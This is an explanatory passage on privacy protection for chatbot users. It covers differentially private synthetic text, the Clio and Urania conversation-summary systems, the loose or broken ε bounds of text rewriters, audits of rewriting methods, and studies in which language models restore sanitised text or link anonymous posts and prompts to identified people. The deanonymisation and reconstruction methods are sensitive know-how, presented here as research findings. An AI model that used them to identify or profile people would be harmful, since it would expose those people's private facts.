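Sorting news by topic is a weak test of synthetic text, because a modern model can do it without seeing any private data. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues tested whether synthetic text could teach a model something it didn't know. They wrote a corpus about invented creatures and collected news articles published after the model was trained. In the main test, about 200 separate records supported each fact about a creature, and at least 200 articles supported each news fact.

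They produced synthetic versions by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models, trained fresh copies of the same models on the results, and asked factual questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for the model with four billion parameters:

| Training text | Invented creatures | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Original corpus | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
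| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Synthetic text can carry facts, but private fine-tuning lost nearly all of them, even at an ε too large to guarantee much privacy. At ε = 10, training on the synthetic news reduced the model's knowledge. Private evolution, tested on a smaller model, also did no better than no training. Yet the private texts still resembled the original corpus overall, with the creature texts scoring 0.73 on a measure of resemblance at ε = 10, compared with 0.83 without privacy.

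The definition of DP doesn't require this loss. At ε = 10, the bound for a fact in 200 records is a factor of e^2000, so the guarantee leaves a model free to learn it. The same arithmetic worried Brown and colleagues in the case of the journalists. The loss probably comes from the training, since models trained privately on the original corpus did about as badly. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect the limit on gradient length. Names and numbers are hard for a model to predict, so they produce long gradients, which the limit cuts the most.

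These models were small, and larger ones might retain more. For now, a data holder can expect private synthetic text to show how people write and roughly what they write about, but not the specific facts they report.

### Clio and Urania

Analysts who study chatbot use often need only the broad subjects of conversations, so central differential privacy suits their task. Anthropic's Clio reports these subjects without a formal privacy guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that has one.

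There is no figure for how much private information Clio's layers of filters let through, so the evidence comes from tests. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations. In 2026, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the outputs of its three outside studies. The team identified no one but linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered illnesses from 26 percent of invented target chats when it held 1,000 other chats, and from 2 percent when it held 100,000. They dispute that the Imperial audit rules out their attack.

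Exact counts can also reveal suppressed information. Anthropic describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent showed low frustration and 29 percent medium. The system suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to an identifiable person. Differential privacy would add noise to the counts, which would obscure that conversation whether or not it could identify anyone.

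Urania begins much as Clio does, with a model summarising each conversation, and then adds noise at each point where the conversations affect the output:

1. A DP clustering method chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that fall below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
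4. A model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

The total ε is the sum of the budgets for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts, plus the budget for building the keyword list if that also uses private data. The proof holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions. If a model copied out a whole conversation, it could still add at most five words from the list to the counts, and the last model doesn't receive the conversation.

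This protection loses many topics. Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. At the loosest setting, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72 percent of the imitation's topics. At the strictest, it produced about 300 groups and covered 8 percent. The components of ε add up to about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest. Because e^17 is about 24 million, the cap of five keywords is more reassuring than the stated bound at the loosest setting.

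The descriptions also become vague. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The imitation of Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A judge model still chose Urania's descriptions 62 to 70 percent of the time, but it rated both systems poorly, with averages below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

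Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, so for someone who mentions epilepsy in 20 conversations, the bound on privacy loss is 20 times larger. The guarantee also covers only the published descriptions, not the original conversations that the provider holds.

Clio can answer questions that a list of keywords can't, such as whether the assistant pushed back on a user. One outside team found that people were handing over consequential work in more than half of conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). But mistakes in such findings are hard to catch, because no one is allowed to read the conversations behind them. Anthropic withheld the answers to one question from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

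### One person, one message

None of these collective methods helps the warehouse worker. Even a perfect synthetic dataset or summary of what thousands of people ask about illness at work wouldn't tell this worker what to do before asking for day shifts. A useful answer has to depend on the worker's own message, and differential privacy limits how much any one person's message can affect the output. A local model can respond to that message, but its answer won't always be good enough.

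Protected hardware comes closest to meeting the need. The strong model receives the diagnosis, the shifts and the custody arrangement as the worker typed them, so no detail is lost from the question, and the provider's staff can't read the message. Nobody has to decide which details matter. If protected hardware works and is available, it is better than any rewriter for a single question to a remote model.

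The worker, like any user, can run a rewriter in front of any chatbot, but only the provider can put its best model on protected hardware. A provider that does so can no longer study conversations or check them by hand for misuse.

The user must also trust the company that made the chip, and whoever checked that the approved software keeps no copies. The provider usually keeps the machines in its own buildings, and researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. Even when the protection works, the provider may see which account sent a message, when, and roughly how long it was. If the model looks something up on the web, that query leaves the protected memory, and the user must again decide how much of the question to reveal.

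## What a stated privacy budget says about a paraphrase

Supporters of provable privacy value a rewriter with a stated ε because the bound holds against every attacker. Critics reply that for a whole paraphrase the bound is usually too large to rule anything out. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the nominal ε, which is the bound a method proves, with the empirical ε, which is the privacy loss an actual attack demonstrates. The two are often very far apart for rewritten text, and a few methods have leaked more than their published proofs allowed.

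### The budget for one paraphrase

DP-Prompt, which paraphrases by drawing each token at random, has the bound ε = 2n(b2 − b1)/T. Suppose the clipped scores span a range of 5, the temperature T is 1.5, and the paraphrase has 100 tokens. Then

ε per token = 2 × 5 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7

ε for the paraphrase = 100 × 2 × 5 / 1.5 ≈ 667

Since e^667 is on the order of 10^289, a given paraphrase can, under the bound, be 10^289 times as likely to come from the warehouse worker's question as from a pancake recipe. This gives no practical protection. Even with one token's share of the budget, ε = 6.7, an attacker choosing between two equally likely originals could be right 99.9 percent of the time.

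The calculation also slightly understates the total budget, because a guarantee made before the model starts writing has to assume the longest paraphrase allowed. Utpala and colleagues set a limit of 150 tokens for their open models, which makes the total 1,000. More refined composition rules reduce the total substantially only when the budget per token is small, and at 6.7 per token they barely reduce it.

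Bringing the 100-token paraphrase down to ε = 1 would require a temperature of 1,000. The most likely token would then be e^(5/1000) times as likely as the least likely one, a difference of about 0.5 percent. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the output would be random words.

A range of 5 is also narrower than the ranges researchers use. Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, recorded the scores that a small Flan-T5 model produced and set the clipping range at 26.71. At T = 1.5, that gives an ε of 35.6 per token, or about 3,560 for 100 tokens. *DP-GTR* (2025) lists per-token budgets for several models at the same temperature, from 12.9 for a Llama model to 117.3 for GPT-2. A reader can therefore tell little about ε from the temperature without the clipping range.

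Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, tested what happens with a narrow range. They ran DP-Prompt on 100 European court cases with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and allowed up to 900 tokens. Their attacker had the whole document except for one kind of detail, such as names, and had to pick the missing details from five candidates. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The values of ε below follow from the formula:

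| Score range and temperature | ε for 900 tokens | Attacker right | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, T = 1.75 | 5,143 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 5, T = 0.75 | 12,000 | 27% | 0.16 |
| 50, T = 1.75 | 51,429 | 29% | 0.24 |
| 50, T = 0.75 | 120,000 | 57% | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase with no privacy method | None | 63% | 0.83 |

With a range of 5, the output was garbled at every temperature tested. So in the worked example above, the user would probably get both an ε of 667 and unreadable text. The paraphrase was good at an ε of 120,000, but there the attacker did nearly as well as against a model with no privacy protection.

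Thareja and colleagues get a much smaller ε with their own method, DP-Fusion, which protects less. Someone must first mark the sensitive words. For each new token, DP-Fusion runs the model with and without those words, then blends the two lists of probabilities so that the result stays close to the list without them. On the court cases, ε was between 16 and 66, and the attacker was right 26 to 29 percent of the time, about the same as when the sensitive words were removed. This ε covers only the marked words in a document whose other words the attacker may already know, so it can't be compared with DP-Prompt's, which covers the swap of one entire document for another. Even at an ε of 16, the bound is e^16, about 9 million, which is a weak guarantee.

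### Several messages about one matter

People usually send more than one message. If the worker asks about the diagnosis, then about driving a forklift, then for a draft letter to the manager, and each rewrite has 100 tokens, the total privacy budget in the worked example is 2,000.

Adding up budgets this large hardly matters, because a budget of 667 already put no meaningful limit on what could leak. But repetition does help a real attacker. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, measured this for numbers such as laboratory results, which an AI agent sends to a medical service with fresh noise each time. The attacker's error averaged 21.8 percent after one noisy release of each value and 6.2 percent after 16. This is close to the expected result, since averaging 16 independent measurements should cut the error to about a quarter.

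Related facts leak information in the same way. If an agent sends a noisy height and, separately, a noisy body mass index, the recipient has two clues to the same height. Anshumaan and colleagues calculate that for common medical formulas, sending such a derived value can raise the effective ε for the original value to more than 100 times the nominal budget.

Their remedy is to add noise to each private value once, store the result, and compute everything else from the stored version. Later messages then use no more of the privacy budget, because of the post-processing property, and in their tests the attacker's error stayed the same no matter how many times it asked. A text rewriter could similarly write one description of the worker's situation and paste it into every prompt. That would stop "epilepsy" from becoming "a neurological condition" in one message and "seizures" in the next. But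 the worker's follow-up questions contain new private facts, which need their own budget. The tests also assumed that the software finds every sensitive value, which is much easier in a table of lab results than in a message about work and family.

Discarded drafts also use up the privacy budget. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) sets out a budget in which every call to the private data uses some of ε, including failed calls and retries. One example schedules four candidate prompts with up to eight attempts each, at ε = 0.025 per attempt, for a total of 32 × 0.025 = 0.8. The plan fixes the number of calls in advance, and the decision to try again may depend only on text that is already privatized. Most users would instead keep retrying until a paraphrase matches what they meant. Choosing a paraphrase this way uses the original text again, so the bound no longer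 covers the message they send.

### When the proof is wrong

All of this assumes that the proof is correct. Mistakes usually occur in the sensitivity, the most that swapping one private input for another can change the numbers to which noise is added. If a designer underestimates it, the noise is too small to guarantee the stated ε.

ADePT, Amazon's sentence-vector method, is the clearest case. It limits each vector's straight-line length to C, then adds Laplace noise. The paper sets the sensitivity to 2C, the greatest possible straight-line distance between two such vectors. But sensitivity for Laplace noise is the greatest possible sum of the absolute differences between the vectors' entries, which can be larger than 2C.

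Habernal gave a counterexample with two-number vectors. With C = 3, it amounts to comparing (2, 2) with (−2, −2). Each has a length of about 2.8, which is below the limit of 3, so the method leaves both unchanged. Their absolute differences, 4 and 4, add up to 8, which exceeds the maximum of 6 assumed in the proof. The true maximum for vectors of n numbers is 2C√n. In 1,024 dimensions the worst-case error is therefore a factor of 32, and a published ε of 1 would actually be 32.

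The ADePT paper did not state the size of its vectors, so nobody outside Amazon could say exactly how wrong its stated privacy budget was. Habernal simulated vectors of only 32 numbers and found that almost no pair stayed within the distance the proof required. Fixing the error with either a stricter limit on the vectors or more noise would damage the text more than the published results suggest.

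Other work has made similar errors. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) reports that a 2020 method limited each entry of a vector to between 0 and 1 and treated the sensitivity of the whole vector as 1. The sensitivity of a vector with D entries can be as high as D, so the noise was too small by a factor of D, and a 2021 paper repeated the error. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) found that general-purpose privacy software often miscalculates sensitivity too.

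A second proof failed for a different reason. Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, examined DPText, whose results looked "too good to be true" for such a small ε. Programmers can produce Laplace noise by putting a uniform random number through a formula. One version of the formula takes numbers from 0 to 1 and another takes numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. DPText used the second version with numbers from 0 to 1, so its noise was never negative. If a private value is either 0 or 1 and the output is 0.1, the value must have been 0. This makes the privacy loss infinite, whatever ε the designers chose.

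Habernal also devised a test for such faults. It adds a method's noise to a vector of zeros or a vector of ones, rounds the result, and guesses the original vector by majority vote. Over 10 million runs on each vector, ADePT's noise and DPText's noise both leaked more than their stated ε allowed. Passing the test doesn't prove a method is sound, because the attack "might be just weak".

### When the proof's conditions don't hold

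DP-Prompt's theorem is sound, but it has conditions. The first is that the language model "has not been pretrained on the private documents distribution". The algebra doesn't depend on this condition, since it holds for any fixed model. The condition excludes a model that already has the private text in its weights. Such a model could reproduce that text in response to some other prompt, and a bound on the original prompt's influence would not prevent this.

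Read literally, the condition almost never holds, because a general-purpose model has trained on film reviews, questions about epilepsy and most other kinds of text. Utpala and colleagues concede that their models may have seen the very reviews used in the experiment. They answer that the models had no paraphrases of those reviews to learn from, and that copying would have shown up when the attacker tried to identify who wrote them. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the condition is still not met. The risk is lower for a worker typing a new question, because the message did not exist when the model was trained.

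Clipping is a more practical difficulty, because a user who reaches a model through a company's interface usually can't clip the scores and may not know whether the company removes unlikely tokens. Utpala and colleagues offer the limit set by the computer's number format as a fallback, but that limit is enormous. Their open models used a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, so the scores could span about 131,000, and at T = 1.5 the bound would be about 175,000 per token. They left clipping off in their main comparison of open models, to match GPT-3.5, and tested it separately.

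The text of a paraphrase may not show whether it has a privacy guarantee. Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote blog posts using DP-Prompt with clipping, which has a proven guarantee, and without clipping, which does not. At ε = 50 per token, both versions scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. A classifier trained on rewritten posts identified authors about equally well from both, scoring 34 and 33 out of 100, against 66 on the originals.

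They also tried sampling from the three most likely tokens, which has no privacy guarantee. This kept slightly less of the meaning than DP-Prompt at ε = 100 per token and hid authors' identities slightly better. The privacy gain outweighed the loss of meaning across their three attacks only at ε = 25 per token, where the text was barely readable. Clipping did help at that setting, raising similarity from 0.35 to 0.59.

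### Measuring what methods leak

Since the nominal figures cover different units and vary in how loose they are, Li and colleagues set out in March 2026 to measure six methods on one scale. Their audit, TeDA, plays a simple guessing game:

1. Pick two texts from a dataset, the second as unlike the first as possible.
2. Choose one of them at random and rewrite it.
3. Show an attacker the rewrite and both originals, and ask which one it came from.

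The experiment ran 10,000 rounds for each method and setting, with values of ε up to 2,500. The texts were airline queries, sentences from film reviews, requests to a voice assistant, and customer reviews from Trustpilot. One attacker was Qwen3, an eight-billion-parameter language model that read the texts. Another turned the texts into embeddings and chose the original whose embedding was nearest to the rewrite's.

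The score follows from the definition of differential privacy. If a method satisfies ε and both originals are equally likely, no attacker can be right with a probability p above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Turning this around gives

ε ≥ ln(p/(1 − p))

An attacker who is right half the time does no better than guessing, so the empirical ε is 0. One who is right 75 percent of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so ε is at least ln 3, about 1.1, the same as in the coin-flip survey. At 99 percent, ε is at least about 4.6. For methods with a small allowance δ, the audit subtracts δ from p in the numerator.

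To allow for luck, Li and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval for p. Even if all 10,000 guesses are correct, that lower end is only about 99.95 percent, so the score can't exceed about 7.54. A method scores this high only when every guess is correct, and its true ε could be any higher value. A million trials would raise the ceiling only to about 12. No test of this kind could demonstrate a loss of 667, because that would take roughly 10^289 trials.

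When Qwen3 was the attacker, ADePT and DP-BART scored close to zero on all four datasets, even at nominal budgets of 1,000 or more. DP-Prompt, DP-MLM and DP-Paraphrase, which work token by token, scored far higher. DP-ST, which replaces extracted facts, came in between. The embedding attacker produced the same two groups.

Part of the explanation is that the methods state ε for different units. ADePT and DP-BART state it for a whole sentence, and the token-based methods state it for each token. DP-Prompt splits the request "listen to westbam alumb allergic on google music" into 12 tokens, and DP-MLM splits it into 8 words, so at a stated ε of 250 their budgets for the whole sentence are 3,000 and 2,000. DP-Prompt returned the sentence unchanged. But the units don't fully explain the difference, because the methods kept the same order when Li and colleagues converted every budget for the airline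 queries to the sentence level.

A low score doesn't by itself show that a method is good, since a program that printed random words would score zero. ADePT's and DP-BART's outputs were mostly unrelated to the input, and classifiers trained on them did badly. Li and colleagues also attacked both methods' noisy vectors before the second network turned them into text. The success of this attack rose steadily with ε and came close to the maximum. At large budgets the vector still identified the original, so most of the text's apparent privacy came from the second network's failure to reconstruct the sentence. No theorem guarantees that this failure will continue, and a better network could make the text more useful and more revealing with no change in ε.

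Two of the curves were odd. DP-BART's measured loss fell when its nominal ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, even though there was less noise. At 2,500, its output often turned into stock phrases such as "The following is a rush transcript". Li and colleagues suggest that when the shortened vectors have almost no noise, they cause the network to reproduce text it has memorised. The vectors themselves became easier to tell apart, as they should, so the problem seems to be in the step that generates the text.

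DP-Paraphrase's measured loss barely changed with the budget. The audit used a reconstruction because the original code was never public, and its GPT-2 model was trained on simple descriptive sentences. The model tended to produce sentences like "The people are on the internet" whatever the input. For the request to play music, the chance of starting with "The" was 72 percent at ε = 2,500, and the chance of starting with "listen" was never above 0.23 percent. A larger ε reinforced the model's usual phrasing more than it brought the output closer to the user's text.

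### Why a huge ε can go with a small leak

Defenders of large budgets can point to these results. The bound describes the worst case, which no real pair of documents reaches under DP-Prompt. To reach it, the model would have to give the chosen token the top score and every other token the bottom score when it reads one document, and do the exact reverse when it reads the other, at all 100 positions. At an ε of 51,429 in the test by Thareja and colleagues, the attacker was right 29 percent of the time, not far above chance, but the text had also lost most of its meaning.

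Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, give a theoretical version of this defence for collections of data. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every record except the target's. Lowy, Li and colleagues consider a more realistic attacker, who knows only that the collection is a random half of some larger group, such as a hospital's patients. Against this attacker, a method with ε = 7.5 protects some groups as well as ε = 0.1 would, lowering the bound on the attacker's success from 99.9 percent to 52.5 percent.

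Most of that reassurance is lost for a single message. The ordinary attacker does badly because they are uncertain about the other records, and a lone prompt has no other records. Lowy and colleagues prove that for a collection of one record, their weaker guarantee must be as strict as differential privacy to hold for every possible pair of texts. A particular pair may still be much harder to tell apart than the bound guarantees, but a user cannot know that before sending the message.

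Even for collections, the experimental results are mixed. *Stolen Memories* (2019) attacked models trained with differential privacy and concluded that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". A model trained with a large ε can leak little, but the ε doesn't guarantee this. Any assurance has to come from the results of attacks on the model, and weak attacks can miss leakage.

### What an audit can miss

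TeDA's two attackers, Qwen3 and an embedding attacker, succeeded on different rewrites. When DP-MLM turned "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing", Qwen3 recognised the source but the embedding attacker did not. Only the embedding attacker recognised the source of one of DP-Prompt's rewrites. The overall ranking of methods also stayed the same when the wrong answer resembled the right one and when there were more candidates, but the scores changed, so the ranking is better evidence than any single score.

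Neither attacker was adapted to the method it was attacking, and that may matter most for DP-BART. At ε = 1,000, one customer's comment about finally getting something to work came out twice in three runs as "If you live in Northern California, it's a good time to try and". A comment about a slow game repeatedly became "It's that time of the year again!" An attacker looking for shared meaning finds none in these outputs, but one who ran DP-BART a few times on each candidate could see which of them produces the California sentence. The near-zero score for this method could therefore well be too low.

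Rare failures are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose a rewriter perfectly conceals 99 of every 100 texts and copies the other one unchanged. The attacker would be right 50.5 percent of the time, and the audit, after allowing for chance, would report an empirical ε of zero. DP-ST has this fault because it returns the original text whenever it finds no facts to extract. Li and colleagues tested it only on the Trustpilot reviews, because those were the texts it could reliably extract facts from.

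## What attackers can recover from rewritten text

In the audit by Li and colleagues, the attacker was given two possible originals and only had to pick the one that had been rewritten. Real attackers rarely have either original. They may know a few things about a person and want to learn the rest, or they may hold many rewritten messages and want to know which ones the same person wrote. Both tasks require the facts in a text but not its exact wording, so a paraphrase protects the writer only as far as it removes or blurs those facts.

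### From three facts to a whole record

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested what happens when a data holder publishes rewritten records. Their attacker knows three facts about someone in the dataset, perhaps from social media or from knowing the person, and wants to find out more. The test has two steps:

1. The attacker compares each fact with every statement in the published records, using software that matches by meaning, and picks the record with the most matches.
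2. A language model checks each claim in the person's original record against the record that the attacker picked.

A claim scores 0 if the picked record gives the same information, 1 if nothing in the record supports it, and 0.5 for anything between. The average score is called the semantic distance, and a higher value means more privacy. The three facts come at random from the original record, but a model rewords them first because an acquaintance would rarely know the record's exact phrasing.

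Xin and colleagues used two datasets. MedQA consists of medical exam questions with a description of a patient, and its utility score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the rewritten description. WildChat is a public archive of real ChatGPT conversations, and its utility score reflects how well the rewritten conversations keep the original mix of topics. In the paraphrase method, GPT-4o removes personal clues from each text and then rewords the result. Each cell below gives MedQA first and WildChat second:

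| Version of the text | Semantic distance | Right record found | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 / 0.15 | 92% / 97% | 0.69 / 0.92 |
| Microsoft's Azure masking tool | 0.26 / 0.26 | 79% / 82% | 0.67 / 0.96 |
| GPT-4o sanitising, then paraphrasing | 0.33 / 0.38 | 70% / 74% | 0.67 / 0.57 |
| Detector that blurs self-disclosures | 0.55 / 0.29 | 55% / 82% | 0.62 / 0.96 |
| Adversarial anonymisation, three rounds | 0.53 / 0.46 | 54% / 65% | 0.62 / 0.92 |

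On MedQA, paraphrasing barely reduced utility, but the attacker still found the right patient 70 percent of the time. The clinical facts survived, which probably explains both results. A model could still use them to answer the question, and an attacker could still use them to match the patient. On WildChat, adversarial anonymisation, the loop in which a rewriter responds to a simulated attacker's guesses, hid more than paraphrasing and distorted the mix of topics much less.

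According to the paper's abstract, Azure's tool fails to protect 74 percent of the information in MedQA, which is 1 minus the tool's score of 0.26. This is a loose reading of the score, because a claim can get half marks and even the untouched text scored 0.15. The test could therefore have shown at most 85 percent leakage, and masking reduced that by 11 points.

A measure based on shared words would have hidden the problem. On that measure, the paraphrased patient records scored 0.83 for privacy, but the untouched originals scored 0.71. Judging a rewriter by how different its output looks therefore mostly measures the change in wording.

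The attacker's success also depended on which facts they knew. The first statements in a patient record usually give age, sex and the main complaint, while the last ones often give details such as laboratory results. Against paraphrased text, an attacker who knew the first three facts found the right record 61 percent of the time, and one who knew the last three found it 80 percent of the time. For adversarial anonymisation, the figures were 39 and 64 percent. The rewriters had evidently learned to recognise the usual kinds of personal information, which don't include blood test results. Adversarial anonymisation was also set up to hide only eight attributes, none of them medical.

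A stronger model again found more in the same text. When GPT-4o replaced a small Llama model as the judge of the claims, the semantic distance for paraphrased patient records fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Xin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was better at inferring the original content from what remained.

They also tested synthetic records with a differential privacy guarantee. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the patient descriptions with added noise, then gave it each exam question and answer and had it write a matching patient description. At ε = 1,024, the semantic distance was 0.90. The attacker's three facts, scored as if they were the published record, got 0.80, so the synthetic record matched the real patient less closely than what the attacker already knew. But a model using the synthetic records answered only 42 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 44 percent when it had no patient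 record.

Without the privacy method, GPT-2's records scored 0.52 for semantic distance and 0.61 for utility. Most of the change came with the very weak guarantee at ε = 1,024, and tightening ε to 3 moved the scores only to 0.92 and 0.41. A bound of e^1024 rules out nothing, so the measured privacy must come mainly from the damage to the text. One record written at ε = 3 reports a normal physical examination, then describes tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

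Xin and colleagues attribute this result to one training method, not to a limit of differential privacy. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and a newer model might well write more useful patient records at the same ε, but the semantic distance could then fall too.

### Restoring the original words

An attacker can also try to undo the rewriting. This is easiest when the method replaces one word at a time, because each output word then stands for exactly one original word.

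Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible guess against such methods. If the output contains the word y, the probability that the original word was x is, by Bayes' rule,

Pr(x | y) = Pr(y | x) × Pr(x) / Pr(y)

Here Pr(y | x) is the chance that the method turns x into y, which anyone can calculate if the method is public, and Pr(x) is how common x is in texts of that kind. Suppose a method turns "epilepsy" into "asthma" 2 percent of the time and "eczema" into "asthma" 3 percent of the time. If people asking about night shifts mention epilepsy twice as often as eczema, then an attacker who sees "asthma" can infer that "epilepsy" is a more likely original than "eczema", by 4 to 3. In a fuller version of the attack, the attacker also considers how well each candidate fits the surrounding words. If the rewritten text still mentions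 seizures, "epilepsy" is the obvious choice.

An attacker who considers each word separately can't do better than the first version, so its success rate is the upper limit for attacks of that type. Tong and colleagues could only estimate the limit for the version that uses context. For sentences from film reviews at ε = 4 per word, they estimated it at 52.5 percent of the words that the method treats as sensitive. A practical attack that estimated the probabilities from 1,000 similar sentences recovered 50.3 percent, a 46 percent improvement on the best earlier attack. With about 200 sentences, it recovered 47 percent.

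Attackers can recover words without breaking the privacy guarantee. At ε = 4, the guarantee allows a single output word to multiply the odds between two candidate words by up to about 55, and each neighbouring word adds another clue. A per-word ε that looks small can therefore let an attacker recover half the words.

Tong and colleagues did not test paraphrases by language models. Their calculation requires the probability that one word is replaced by another, but a paraphrase does not replace text word by word.

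Language models can attack both kinds of text, because they fill gaps from general knowledge. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, asked a range of models to restore 284 short Wikipedia passages after word replacement. They counted names, dates, places and similar items that were missing from the altered text. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest attackers:

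| ε per word | Passages with at least one item recovered | Missing items recovered | Added items that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94% | 56% | 55% |
| 8 | 77% | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 9% | 1% | 2% |

The paper leads with the first column of results, which counts a whole passage as a success if the model recovers even one date. The other columns are more informative and show that, at ε = 8, the model recovered about a quarter of the missing items and most of the items it added were wrong. An attacker without the original would have trouble telling the recovered facts from the invented ones.

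The choice of passages also helped the attackers a great deal. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, word replacement had changed Copenhagen to Lewisham and the 59th contest to the 31st, but it had left "eurovision" and "2014", from which a model trained on Wikipedia can recover the rest. Pang and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on these passages. They report similar results for smaller models on passages that were not in their training data, but these also described public events, whereas a model can't learn the warehouse worker's illness from an encyclopedia.

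Attacks on GPT-3.5's paraphrases, made with DP-Prompt, recovered far fewer missing items, at most about 16 percent, because the paraphrases had hidden so little. The Eurovision paraphrase, for example, kept the city, the winning singer, the song, the broadcaster and the venue. When one Llama model was asked to restore the original text, it changed the paraphrase's correct account of the 2014 contest into an account of the 2013 contest in Malmö.

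A 2025 study of word replacement by Meisenbacher and colleagues found that reconstruction can also help the person publishing the text. They altered Yelp reviews by ten authors with the method of Feyisetan and colleagues, at a base setting of ε = 10 per word, then had GPT-4o mini restore them. The restored reviews read better and were closer in meaning to the originals (similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.53). An attacker who had trained on text processed the same way identified the author 51 percent of the time, down from 76 percent before restoration. The model had probably masked traces of each author's style with its own. It also changed the number of words, which word replacement alone would reveal.

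Results on other texts were less encouraging. With the same method and setting, an attacker trained on original Enron emails identified the sender of 12 percent of the altered emails and 23 percent of the restored ones. A classifier that sorted posts from a mental health forum by condition was 63 percent accurate before restoration and 52 percent accurate after it. The effects also depended on which model did the restoring.

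The rise on the Enron emails shows that the altered emails were already at least as revealing as the restored ones. GPT-4o mini had only the altered emails to work from, and an attacker could have run the same model on them, so the 12 percent reflected a weak attack. A fall in the attacker's success is harder to interpret. Restoration may have destroyed information about the author, in which case the protection is real as long as nobody else gets the altered version. Or the information may still be there in a form that this attacker could not use.

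Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend adding fairly strong noise, testing several models for restoring the text, and publishing the best model's output. Restoring the text uses no extra privacy budget, but choosing a model by comparing its output with the private originals would.

### Linking people by what they write about

The most powerful recent attacks identify the writer without trying to restore the original words. *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes a system in which a language model first condenses everything a person has posted into a short profile of their work, interests and circumstances. The system then searches for other profiles with a similar meaning, has a stronger model compare the most likely matches, and guesses only when its confidence is high enough.

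The system discards most of the original wording in its first step, so paraphrasing the posts beforehand mostly does what that step would do anyway. The profile may include a note on writing style, which a paraphrase could change, but the facts in the profile stay the same.

In the main test of *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the attacker tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers had first used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system found the right account for 45 percent of the people, with 99 percent of its guesses correct. An older matching method, based on lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent at the same precision.

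The amount someone reveals matters more than their wording. In a second test, the system was tested on matching people across two sets of Reddit communities using only their opinions of films. With 90 percent of its guesses correct, it matched 3 percent of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Rewording every review but keeping the titles and opinions would probably have made little difference.

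A gap in time between a person's posts gives only partial protection against matching them. In a third test, the researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, one year apart so that the two sets would not cover the same events. They added the later comments of 5,000 other people as decoys. The system still matched about a third of the users, and 99 percent of its guesses were correct.

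A remote provider could use the same approach on prompts. Some users send their messages through an anonymising proxy, which forwards them without a name, account or internet address. But the provider may still have conversations from when those users were logged in. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a provider could link the anonymous messages to the earlier conversations, using about 172,000 WildChat conversations from 25,000 users and about 4,000 coding conversations from 146 users. The researchers treated the latest quarter of each collection as anonymous, as if everyone had switched to a proxy on the same day.

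The attack turned each conversation into an embedding and looked for the closest match among the older, identified ones. Pham and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly matched no more than 10 percent of the users with no earlier history. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of the returning coders and up to about 10 percent of the returning WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

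The researchers then rewrote the prompts in several ways. One method put everything into formal language and the active voice. Another, from an existing anonymity service, replaced identifiers with placeholders and removed emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. A third added text designed to mislead the attacker's software about the topic. None substantially reduced the number of people identified.

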